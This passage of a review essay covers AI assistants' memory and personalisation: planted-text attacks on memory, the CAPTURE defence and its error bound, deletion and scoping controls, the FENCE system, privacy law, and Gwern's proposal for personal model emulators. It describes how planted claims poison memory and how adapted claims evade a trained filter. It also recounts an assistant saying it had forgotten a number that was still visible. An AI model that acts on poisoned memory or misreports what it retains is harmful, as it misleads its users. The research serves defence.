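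Shared names are another source of error. Deng and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Stale, Misattributed, or Late*, ran 1,200 simulated requests through a memory system that had correctly removed all out-of-date facts. In 12% of the requests, the system still gave the model a fact about a different person with the same first name. All these errors came from the 223 requests with an ambiguous name. The correct fact usually ranked first, so the model might still have answered correctly.

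Group conversations are harder still. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) note in *GroupMemBench* that many memory systems keep a separate store for each user but don't record who said what within it. When two statements conflict, these systems also overwrite the older one, even though the statements can come from two colleagues who want different things. The best system correctly answered 46% of questions about simulated workplace discussions, barely more than the 43% that a simple keyword search answered. Those scores are low partly because the researchers kept only questions that another retrieval system had failed to answer.

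### Text written to influence assistants

Some people write text in the hope that assistants will remember it. In a security report, Microsoft (2026) describes 50 distinct attempts it found over 60 days to make assistants remember a company favourably, for example as a trusted source on health or finance. They came from 31 legitimate businesses, including one that sells security products. Microsoft doesn't report how many users' assistants had their memories changed, but says the attempts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time.

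Experiments suggest that outside text often gets into memory. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) found that assistants stored invented facts about their users from outside material, in up to 99.8% of cases with GPT-5.5. This can happen without anyone telling the assistant to save the text. In *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026), an agent read social media content in the background, and its routine saving moved some of it into long-term memory.

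Stored text doesn't always affect later behaviour. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) exposed agents to one piece of outside text and then gave them further tasks. Four of the five memory systems stored the text in at least 97% of runs, and Mem0 stored it in 61%. But the agents did what the text's author wanted in only 8% to 21% of later tasks, depending on the memory system. In one run, a system called Graphiti had stored the text word for word, but its search returned short facts that left the text out.

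Text tailored to each memory system raised the rates to between 9% and 46%. In a separate test with more varied tasks, the researchers first filled the memory with about 50 ordinary conversations, and the rates were between 0% and 5%. An assistant with years of the manager's conversations in memory may therefore be harder to influence than a new one. But with one system, the agent still followed the outside text at least once in 45% of these runs.

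### What filters miss and what they block

A system could check text before storing it, but the check can miss false statements. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) added 360 false statements to a memory system, about 1.2% of its contents, and the system's accuracy on questions about past conversations fell from 85% to 30%. Its filter had caught 83% of hidden instructions in another test, but it rejected none of the 360 statements. One was that the user had 15 playlists, when the correct number was 20, and nothing in the wording of such a statement shows that it is false.

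The system can also give preference to trusted sources. Karunanidhi's ranks notes by a score that includes $w_s$ times the note's similarity to the question and $w_t$ times a trust value, which is 0.7 for the user's conversations and 0 for outside text. Other things being equal, an outside note ranks higher only if its similarity exceeds the other note's by more than

$$\frac{0.7\,w_t}{w_s}.$$

With the default weights ($w_t = 0.15$, $w_s = 0.60$), this margin is 0.175. The false statements outscored the genuine evidence by 0.32, so the default setting had almost no effect. Changing $w_t$ to 0.35 and $w_s$ to 0.45 widened the margin to 0.54 and raised accuracy from 30% to 47.5%.

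When the true answers came from outside sources, the stricter setting excluded all of them, and accuracy fell from 86% to 4%. For the manager, a setting like this could block the company's own style guide along with a supplier's advertising. Karunanidhi suggests limiting how much of the retrieved text can come from outside sources, but hasn't tested this.

### The limit on simple rules

Hossain and colleagues prove that some version of this trade-off affects every rule that uses only two facts about a new claim. One is how long ago the user last confirmed the preference that the claim contradicts. The other is the channel the claim came through, such as the user's messages or a document. The rule can accept a planted claim (a false acceptance) or reject a genuine change (a false rejection), and the two error rates satisfy

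$$\text{false acceptances} + \text{false rejections} \geq 1 - \delta.$$

Here $\delta$ measures how well timing and channel distinguish planted claims from genuine changes. It is 0 if both kinds of claim have the same mix of timings and channels, and 1 if the mixes don't overlap.

To prove this, we can write the sum of the error rates as 1 minus the gap between the share of genuine changes the rule accepts and the share of planted claims it accepts. The rule has to treat claims with the same timing and channel alike, so this gap can't be larger than $\delta$.

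For example, suppose 60% of genuine changes arrive in the user's messages and 40% in documents. For planted claims, the figures are 30% and 70%, because users sometimes paste outside text into their messages. If timing provides no further help, $\delta$ is half the sum of the differences:

$$\delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|0.6-0.3| + |0.4-0.7|\big) = 0.3.$$

The two error rates must therefore add up to at least 70%.

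| Rule | Planted claims accepted | Genuine changes rejected | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Accept claims in messages only | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Accept a random half of claims in messages | 15% | 70% | 85% |
| Accept nothing | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The second rule reaches the limit, so no other rule based only on timing and channel could improve the sum. If planted and genuine claims are equally common, the second rule makes the wrong decision 35% of the time.

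An outsider who can choose the timing and channel will try to make $\delta$ small, so the general form of the bound uses the smallest value an outsider could achieve. Hossain and colleagues couldn't measure that smallest value, but they estimated $\delta$ at 0.335 for one set of 480 planted claims, each matched with a similar genuine change. This puts the limit at 66.5%. A filter that accepted only claims from the user's channel let through 20.8% of the planted claims and rejected 45.6% of the genuine changes. Before rounding, these two error rates add up to exactly the limit, so timing couldn't have improved on the filter in these cases.

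The user's history can help, for instance by showing whether the manager has switched between short and long reports before. A separate model that read the whole history classified 83.5% of matched claims correctly, so its two error rates added up to about 33%, half the limit for rules that use only timing and channel.

### Why asking escapes the limit

The bound applies to decisions based on what the assistant already has. If the assistant asks the manager, "Do you want longer reports from now on?", the answer is new information that the author of a planted sentence can't supply. Hossain and colleagues show that asking is worthwhile when the assistant's chance of guessing wrong is greater than

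$$\kappa + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the chance that the answer is wrong and $\kappa$ is the cost of the interruption, as a fraction of the cost of a mistake. In the example with $\delta = 0.3$, the best rule was wrong 35% of the time. If 8% of answers are wrong and a question costs a tenth as much as a mistake, asking every time has a cost of 0.18, about half as much as guessing. The researchers estimated similar values on their own data, but caution that their cost for a question and the theorem's cost for a mistake may not be on the same scale.

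The argument assumes that no outsider can tamper with the answer. It also defines a genuine change partly as one the user confirms, so the theorem partly assumes that asking the user is useful. A manager who clicks "yes" without reading the question would make $\varepsilon$ much larger.

### CAPTURE's six actions

CAPTURE uses the user's history and can also ask the user. A small model extracts the claim from a message or document, including whether it sounds permanent and where it applies. A second model keeps a numerical summary of the history, adjusted for the time between messages, and chooses one of six actions. The last column shows how often it chose each action when the labels in the researchers' data marked that action as correct.

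| Action | When it would suit the manager's assistant | Chosen when correct |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old preference | The manager was being sarcastic | 82% |
| Add a new one | The manager mentions a new wish, such as a chart on every page | 76% |
| Narrow the old one | The manager wants long reports for lawyers only | 72% |
| Revise the old one | The new boss wants long reports | 73% |
| Hold the claim | The sentence was in an uploaded document | 78% |
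| Ask the user | The evidence fits several explanations | 68% |

A held claim stays in storage but can't affect any answer. If nothing else supports it, CAPTURE discards it after 14 days. The system asks the user when the probabilities of the six actions are too evenly spread. The researchers set the threshold to allow about one question in every twelve interactions.

CAPTURE overwrites a long-standing preference only after strong evidence from the user in two separate sessions, or three times in one. This stops a single planted sentence from replacing the one-page rule, but the manager may have to repeat a clear instruction.

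### How CAPTURE compares with simple rules

Hossain and colleagues tested CAPTURE on 480 conversation histories from 96 simulated users. In the table, a planted claim counts as successful only if it entered usable memory and then changed an answer. The researchers wrote one set of planted claims, and twelve people who hadn't seen CAPTURE wrote another. In the "adapted" test, an attacker with a copy of CAPTURE's trained model reworded the claims to get past the system.

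| Method | Planted claims, researchers' own | Planted claims, outside authors | Planted claims, adapted | Genuine changes followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favour recent statements | 51.6% | 50.4% | Not tested | 85.7% |
| Replace whatever is contradicted | 34.8% | 37.1% | 37.2% | 81.5% |
| Filter by source | 20.0% | 26.3% | 22.1% | 74.1% |
| Another model trained on the same labels | 15.9% | 22.5% | 27.9% | 82.1% |
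| CAPTURE | 11.5% | 18.3% | 24.7% | 83.5% |

CAPTURE made fewer errors of both kinds than the source filter in the original test. It also stored fewer sarcastic remarks, typos and weak hints as new preferences (8.9% compared with 19.6%). The source filter's errors add up to less than 66.5%, but this doesn't contradict the bound, because the planted claims and the genuine changes in this test came from different kinds of conversation, and the matched cases were harder.

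Claims that came directly from outside documents succeeded slightly less often against the source filter (4.8%) than against CAPTURE (7.0%). When users had pasted the outside text into their own messages, the source filter did much worse than CAPTURE (43.6% compared with 17.5%), because it relied on the channel and so treated the pasted text as the user's own.

Much of CAPTURE's advantage seems to come from its training examples, since another model trained on the same labels came close. The adapted claims removed its lead in security. Its 24.7% was higher than the source filter's 22.1%, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. The adapted claims barely affected the source filter because it ignores wording. Keeping CAPTURE's trained model secret might not help much, since the adapted claims also worked against the other trained model. CAPTURE still follows more genuine changes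 of mind, but it adds about two seconds per turn.

Hossain and colleagues also tested CAPTURE on HorizonBench, another team's benchmark, which follows 360 simulated users over about six months and contains no planted claims. CAPTURE resolved 72% of contradictions there, compared with 58% for the method that favours recent statements. On a separate measure of how accurately each system revised its beliefs, the two were almost equal, at 78% and 79%.

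In a test with real people, 40 participants used an ordinary assistant for two to three weeks. The researchers then replayed the conversations to each system, with six planted claims per person. The planted claims changed CAPTURE's answers in 12% of cases and the source filter's in 15%, with widely overlapping margins of error. When CAPTURE asked a question during the replay, the answer came from labels the participants had already given, which the researchers assumed were always correct. The study therefore doesn't show whether a busy manager, asked about a sentence from last week's document, would recognise it as someone else's.

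## Inspecting, undoing and limiting what has been taught

An assistant that learns from the manager's actions can pick up a rule about reports that the manager never stated, so the manager needs a way to find that rule and correct or remove it. In its guidelines for AI products, Microsoft tells designers to make systems learn from people's actions over time, let people express preferences during ordinary use, and give them overall control of what the system monitors and how it behaves.

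### Seeing and correcting what the assistant has stored

According to Anthropic, Claude's settings list everything it remembers by topic, and users can open, edit or delete each item. Gemini's Memory summary is similar. Ellis (2026), in *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*, welcomes it because keeping track of what Gemini remembers can be difficult. However, Keverenge could open it only in a browser, not in Gemini's mobile app.

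ChatGPT's summary may leave things out, but the Sources feature can show, below an answer, which past chat, saved memory, instruction, file or email contributed to it. This suits the manager's problem better than a long list, because the manager can start with a report that is too short and find the note that may have shortened it. OpenAI cautions that Sources may not show every factor, so memory may have influenced an answer even if no note appears.

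Mistakes are fairly easy to correct once the user has found them. The manager can rewrite a topic in Claude's memory, or tell Claude in a chat what to change, and the correction applies from the next conversation. In ChatGPT, the manager can highlight part of the summary and correct it, or choose "Don't mention this again", which reduces future references to the information but doesn't delete the original source.

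### What deletion leaves behind

An assistant can store the same lesson in several places, and deleting one copy usually leaves the others. The table draws on OpenAI's and Anthropic's help pages. For Gemini, it uses Google's instructions as Xu, Ding and colleagues report them in *What should AI forget?* (2026).

| What the user does | What remains |
|---|---|
| Deletes a ChatGPT chat | Any memory that ChatGPT saved separately from it |
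| Deletes a saved memory in ChatGPT | The original remark in past chats, and possibly a log of the deleted memory for up to 30 days |
| Disconnects an app from ChatGPT | Past chats that already used the app's content |
| Deletes a Claude chat | The memory entries Claude made from it |
| Resets Claude's memory | Past chats, which Claude can search on paid plans unless the user turns this off |
| Deletes a Gemini chat | The same information in a connected app, until the user disconnects the app |

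According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a deleted chat disappears from the user's account immediately, but OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, unless the company has already de-identified it.

To remove the one-page rule from ChatGPT completely, the manager would have to check the summary, the saved memories, regular and archived chats, uploaded files and connected apps. If the manager clears the summary, turns memory off and later turns it back on, ChatGPT may relearn the rule from chats still in the history. None of these steps removes a lesson that a company has already trained into a model's weights.

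The effect of a control can also change within months. Under Claude's older memory system, deleting a conversation also removed it from the summary, but now memory entries remain after the conversation is deleted. In August, according to Anthropic, an organisation's owner who turned memory off permanently deleted everyone's memories. By late November, turning it off no longer deleted them, and Claude could use them again if the owner turned memory back on. While memory is off, employees cannot view or delete their entries in the settings.

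### Limiting where a lesson applies

The manager may want to keep the one-page rule but stop Claude from applying it to other work. Claude's projects are now less separate than in August, when Anthropic described each one as having its own memory space. By November, Claude was using a project's memory together with memories from ordinary chats, and could refer to the project's memory outside the project. To keep them separate, the user has to turn off "Use account memory" on the project's page. If the manager teaches the rule in a project for quarterly reports and leaves this setting on, Claude could still apply it to the forty job applications.

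The manager could also review the applications in a chat without memory. In Claude, the user has to turn memory off before sending the first message. The chat stays in the history, so Claude can still find it in searches from other conversations. An incognito chat avoids this, but an employer with a Team or Enterprise plan can still export it.

ChatGPT's temporary chats don't create memories, but they can use existing ones unless the user selects "Unpersonalized" at the start. A manager who opens a temporary chat to avoid the one-page rule may therefore find that it still applies.

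Turning memory off altogether is simpler but loses the useful lessons too. Claude users can pause memory, which keeps the entries but stops Claude from using them, or reset it, which permanently deletes them. In ChatGPT, turning memory off doesn't stop OpenAI from using limited context for safety in rare, high-risk situations.

### Taking memories to another provider

A user who has taught one assistant for years may hesitate to switch to another. Google's *Make the switch* describes a tool that makes switching easier. Gemini supplies a prompt for the user to paste into the old assistant, which then summarises the user's preferences. The user pastes the summary into Gemini, which analyses it and saves the details. Google also lets people import their full chat history. Claude has an experimental feature for importing and exporting memories. OpenAI's memory page describes no equivalent, but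 users can ask ChatGPT what it remembers and copy the answer.

Gaertner (2026), in *A Durable Synthesis of You*, points out that a system, not a person, wrote the "durable synthesis" that Google's demonstration imports. The system assembled it from remarks made over months of chats, so the synthesis records the system's interpretation of what the user meant.

Importing the summary adds two more steps of interpretation, because the old assistant has to summarise its notes and Gemini has to interpret the summary. Either step could turn "one-page quarterly reports" into "prefers short documents". The manager can read the summary before pasting it and restore "quarterly" if it is missing. Importing the chat history preserves the manager's own words, but Gemini has to infer the preferences again. Either way, the old provider keeps its copy until the manager deletes it.

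### What people want an assistant to forget

Most of these controls apply to one memory, one chat or the whole account. Xu and colleagues instead tested a standing rule that lets users state in advance what kinds of information an assistant shouldn't keep.

They first surveyed 146 adults in the United States who had told an AI something and later wanted it to forget. The participants described 179 such incidents, which the researchers sorted into 15 categories. Some categories, such as health and religious beliefs, are familiar from privacy law, but others are less so, including negative self-image, emotional vulnerability and risky conflicts with people outside the family. Context also matters, since someone may be happy for an assistant to remember that they work in technology but not that they are looking for another job. The survey can't show how common it is to want an AI to forget something,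 because the researchers recruited only people who had wanted this.

The FENCE system asks users to choose which categories to protect, with all 15 selected by default. A language model checks each message. If it detects a protected category, FENCE keeps the whole conversation out of memory and deletes it after 24 hours, unless the user chooses a longer period or decides to keep it. The assistant can still use the information during that conversation.

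Fifteen people compared FENCE with a conventional interface, in which they could only inspect and delete memories afterwards. Each used both to deal with the same invented situation, based on something they had once wanted an AI to forget. With the conventional interface, only three found the memory-management page without help. Seven asked the assistant to forget the information or stop keeping it, and two deleted the conversation. One participant asked the assistant to forget a phone number, then tested whether it had. The assistant said it didn't remember the number, but the number was still visible in the chat, and the participant didn't believe the assistant.

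| Measure | Conventional, median | FENCE, median | People who rated FENCE better / the same / worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usability | 5.75 | 6.25 | 10 / 2 / 3 |
| Trust | 3.0 | 4.0 | 10 / 3 / 2 |
| Understanding of how memory behaves | 3.5 | 4.5 | 12 / 2 / 1 |
| Mental effort (lower is better) | 4 | 3 | 7 / 6 / 2 |

All the differences except the one in mental effort were statistically significant. FENCE had an advantage in the third row, because its setup explains how it treats protected conversations. Xu and colleagues also conclude that stronger protection didn't make the assistant less useful, but an hour-long session could hardly have shown this, because participants didn't come back a month later, when they might have needed something the assistant had failed to keep.

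Such losses are likely, because the model that checks messages makes mistakes. In a separate test on 1,300 messages, it found 82% of the category labels that the researchers had assigned, and 32% of its own labels were wrong. Gemini 3.8 Flash found 94%, with a similar share of wrong labels. FENCE can also remove too much when a label is correct. If the manager mentions a migraine while explaining that only quarterly reports need to fit on one page, FENCE discards the explanation too. Participants noticed this problem, and one pointed out that a long chat may contain months of unrelated material and that a novelist may want the assistant to remember a character's traumatic past.

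The closest commercial equivalent is Claude's setting for sensitive topics, but Anthropic's published list doesn't include negative self-image or a secret job search. OpenAI warns that sensitive information can appear in ChatGPT's memory if the user shares it.

### Legal rights over what a user has taught

Data-protection law gives users some rights regardless of an assistant's settings. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can obtain their personal data, have mistakes corrected and, in many circumstances, have the data erased. Dash and colleagues used the right of access to study what ChatGPT had stored. California's privacy law, the CCPA, also gives people a right to have mistakes corrected.

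These rights are easiest to apply to written notes. Loomba and Leong (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, an article from the law firm ZwillGen, explain that companies usually keep saved memories in searchable storage, much like an ordinary database of personal information. In their example, a user with a gluten allergy asks for a bakery for a friend who loves sponge cake, and the system concludes that the user is no longer allergic. They treat this as a problem of accuracy, which the GDPR requires. California law expressly counts inferences as personal information when a company uses them to profile someone, so it can regulate a system's conclusions just as it does the user's own words.

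An inferred preference is harder to dispute than a fact such as an allergy. Suppose the system stores "User prefers formal updates" because the manager usually chose the formal draft, which always came first. If the manager objects, the company could reply that the entry fairly reflects those choices. The manager could answer that it treats a habit as a preference, and ask for "has usually chosen the formal draft" instead.

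Erasing an inference may not last either, because the system can draw the same conclusion again from the same chats. Xu and colleagues argue that assistants should show where a memory came from and what has to change before it stops influencing answers. They also note that the GDPR's general principles, such as collecting no more data than necessary, don't specify how an assistant should turn a conversation into a lasting memory.

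There is a good argument that a per-user adapter is personal data, since a company trains it on one person's history. But a copy of it would give the manager thousands of numbers and no explanation. The company can easily erase the whole adapter by deleting a file. To remove a single lesson, though, it may have to retrain the adapter on the remaining examples, and storing those examples conflicts with the principle of keeping as little data as possible.

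### What users should be unable to teach

Users can correct or delete what they don't want an assistant to have learned, but this doesn't stop them from deliberately teaching it something harmful.

In *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) argue that people should be able to personalise models within limits. They object to training one model for hundreds of millions of people on feedback from typically fewer than 100, who follow guidelines written by a few developers and researchers. Personalisation could give people more control and serve those whose values, dialects or disabilities the default model handles badly. It could also reinforce users' biases, make them dependent, expose private information and deepen political divisions. The benefits and risks often have the same cause. For example, people may rely too much on an assistant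 because it is very useful. Kirk and colleagues therefore don't think developers can simply keep the benefits and remove the risks.

They propose three levels of control, in which no lower level can override a higher one.

| Who decides | What the level covers | How it might apply to the manager |
|---|---|---|
| Lawmakers | Illegal content, such as incitement to genocide or child abuse material | The assistant may not discriminate unlawfully against applicants |
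| The developer | Legal but risky or disputed behaviour, such as promoting far-left or far-right values | One company's assistant writes political jokes for the staff update and another's refuses |
| The user | Whatever remains, such as style, reading level and what memory keeps | Quarterly reports fit on one page |

The companies' memory rules are roughly similar. According to Anthropic, Claude won't store government ID numbers, criminal history, immigration status or anything that violates its usage policy, even for users who have turned on memory for sensitive topics. It doesn't store information about health or religion by default, but users can allow it to. Users control working style and tone from the start. OpenAI lets a parent manage some memory controls on a linked teenager's account. Xu and colleagues object that each company sets these limits itself and can change them whenever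 its product changes.

These rules mainly limit which facts an assistant may store, while Kirk and colleagues are mostly concerned with how it behaves. For example, the manager's assistant could store the note "User prefers candidates without career breaks", which contains nothing on Anthropic's list of forbidden information but could do applicants more harm than a stored passport number would.

The user's level also has a weakness. Kirk and colleagues would let users control style because it creates few risks for others, but flattery is partly a matter of style. If a manager teaches the assistant never to disagree, the lesson may do no harm when the task is writing a birthday speech. But if the manager then asks about disciplining an employee, the same lesson affects the employee, who had no part in teaching it. The limits on what a user can teach should therefore depend on the task as well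 as the lesson.

### The case for a model that emulates one person

In *Guardian Angels*, Gwern Branwen (2026) would give developers almost no say. The essay proposes a separate model for each person, trained continuously on their emails, chats and decisions to emulate their personality, values and preferences. When unsure, the model would ask the person and learn from the answer. The person would decide what was worth doing, and the model would do most of the work. It would have to be able to say whatever the person would say, even if that was rude or heretical. Gwern writes that "the principal's ethics are not the GA-developer's problem", where the principal is the user and GA stands for guardian angel.

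Part of Gwern's argument is that companies have a financial incentive to keep people subscribing, show them advertisements and eventually replace them. The essay describes a great-aunt who deliberately left her voicemail full and had her daughter screen everything, because she no longer trusted herself to handle phone scams. Gwern expects AI to put most people in a similar position and wants everyone to have an advocate to check their messages. This is a strong reason to want an assistant that is loyal to its user and doesn't serve an advertiser or a seller. The GPT-4o update showed that even a company's attempts to please its users can work against them.

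The proposal is still mostly untested. Gwern has founded a start-up to pursue it and was exploring a first prototype this summer, trained on Gwern's own writing. The essay recommends designing for a cost of more than $1,000 a month, at least at first.

The essay also assumes that a model with a person's values is that person's ally "by definition". But some values refer to the person who holds them, so a model that copies a manager's ambition may pursue its own success instead of the manager's. The model is also supposed to produce the person's work "with higher quality", which requires judging what would be better. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't determine which of a person's habits are values and which are mistakes.

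People also have conflicting preferences. A model that emulates someone addicted to sports betting could help them find better odds, as their past behaviour suggests they want, or help them stop, which their regrets may support. Kirk and colleagues warn that systems which profile people can oversimplify fluid identities and so threaten people's freedom to define who they are. A model trained on ten years of the manager's emails may make it harder for the manager to change, for example by continuing to send curt replies after the manager has resolved to be kinder.

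Gwern answers that people should keep developing their ideals and that the model should help them, partly by asking good questions. That works only if the model detects that it needs to ask. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, agents that could ask questions but received no corrections became confidently wrong when preferences changed.

Gwern also wants the number of questions to fall towards a few hard ones a day, so that people think about each one and don't approve everything out of fatigue. But a manager who sees only three decisions a day may gradually lose the knowledge needed to make them well. Gwern also suggests that models of every member of Congress could hold an emergency debate at four in the morning while the members slept. This might predict how the members would have voted, but a real debate also lets them change their minds.

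Gwern expects these models to resist planted instructions, because a model that can identify the person it serves has no reason to send that person's passwords to a stranger. This might well stop crude attacks, but it would do less against text that looks like evidence of what the person wants, such as a planted sentence saying that the manager now prefers long reports. Continuous training would make the damage worse, because it would write the false preference into the weights.

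A more limited advocate would avoid some of these problems. The manager could have one assistant for negotiating with suppliers and another for personal purchases, each with only the information and authority it needs. Neither would have to be a complete copy of the manager, and a mistake in one wouldn't spread to the other. Gwern's case for keeping the developer's values out is most convincing for a model that helps someone think or write in private. It is much weaker for a model that screens job applicants, who need protection from the manager's values as well as the developer's.
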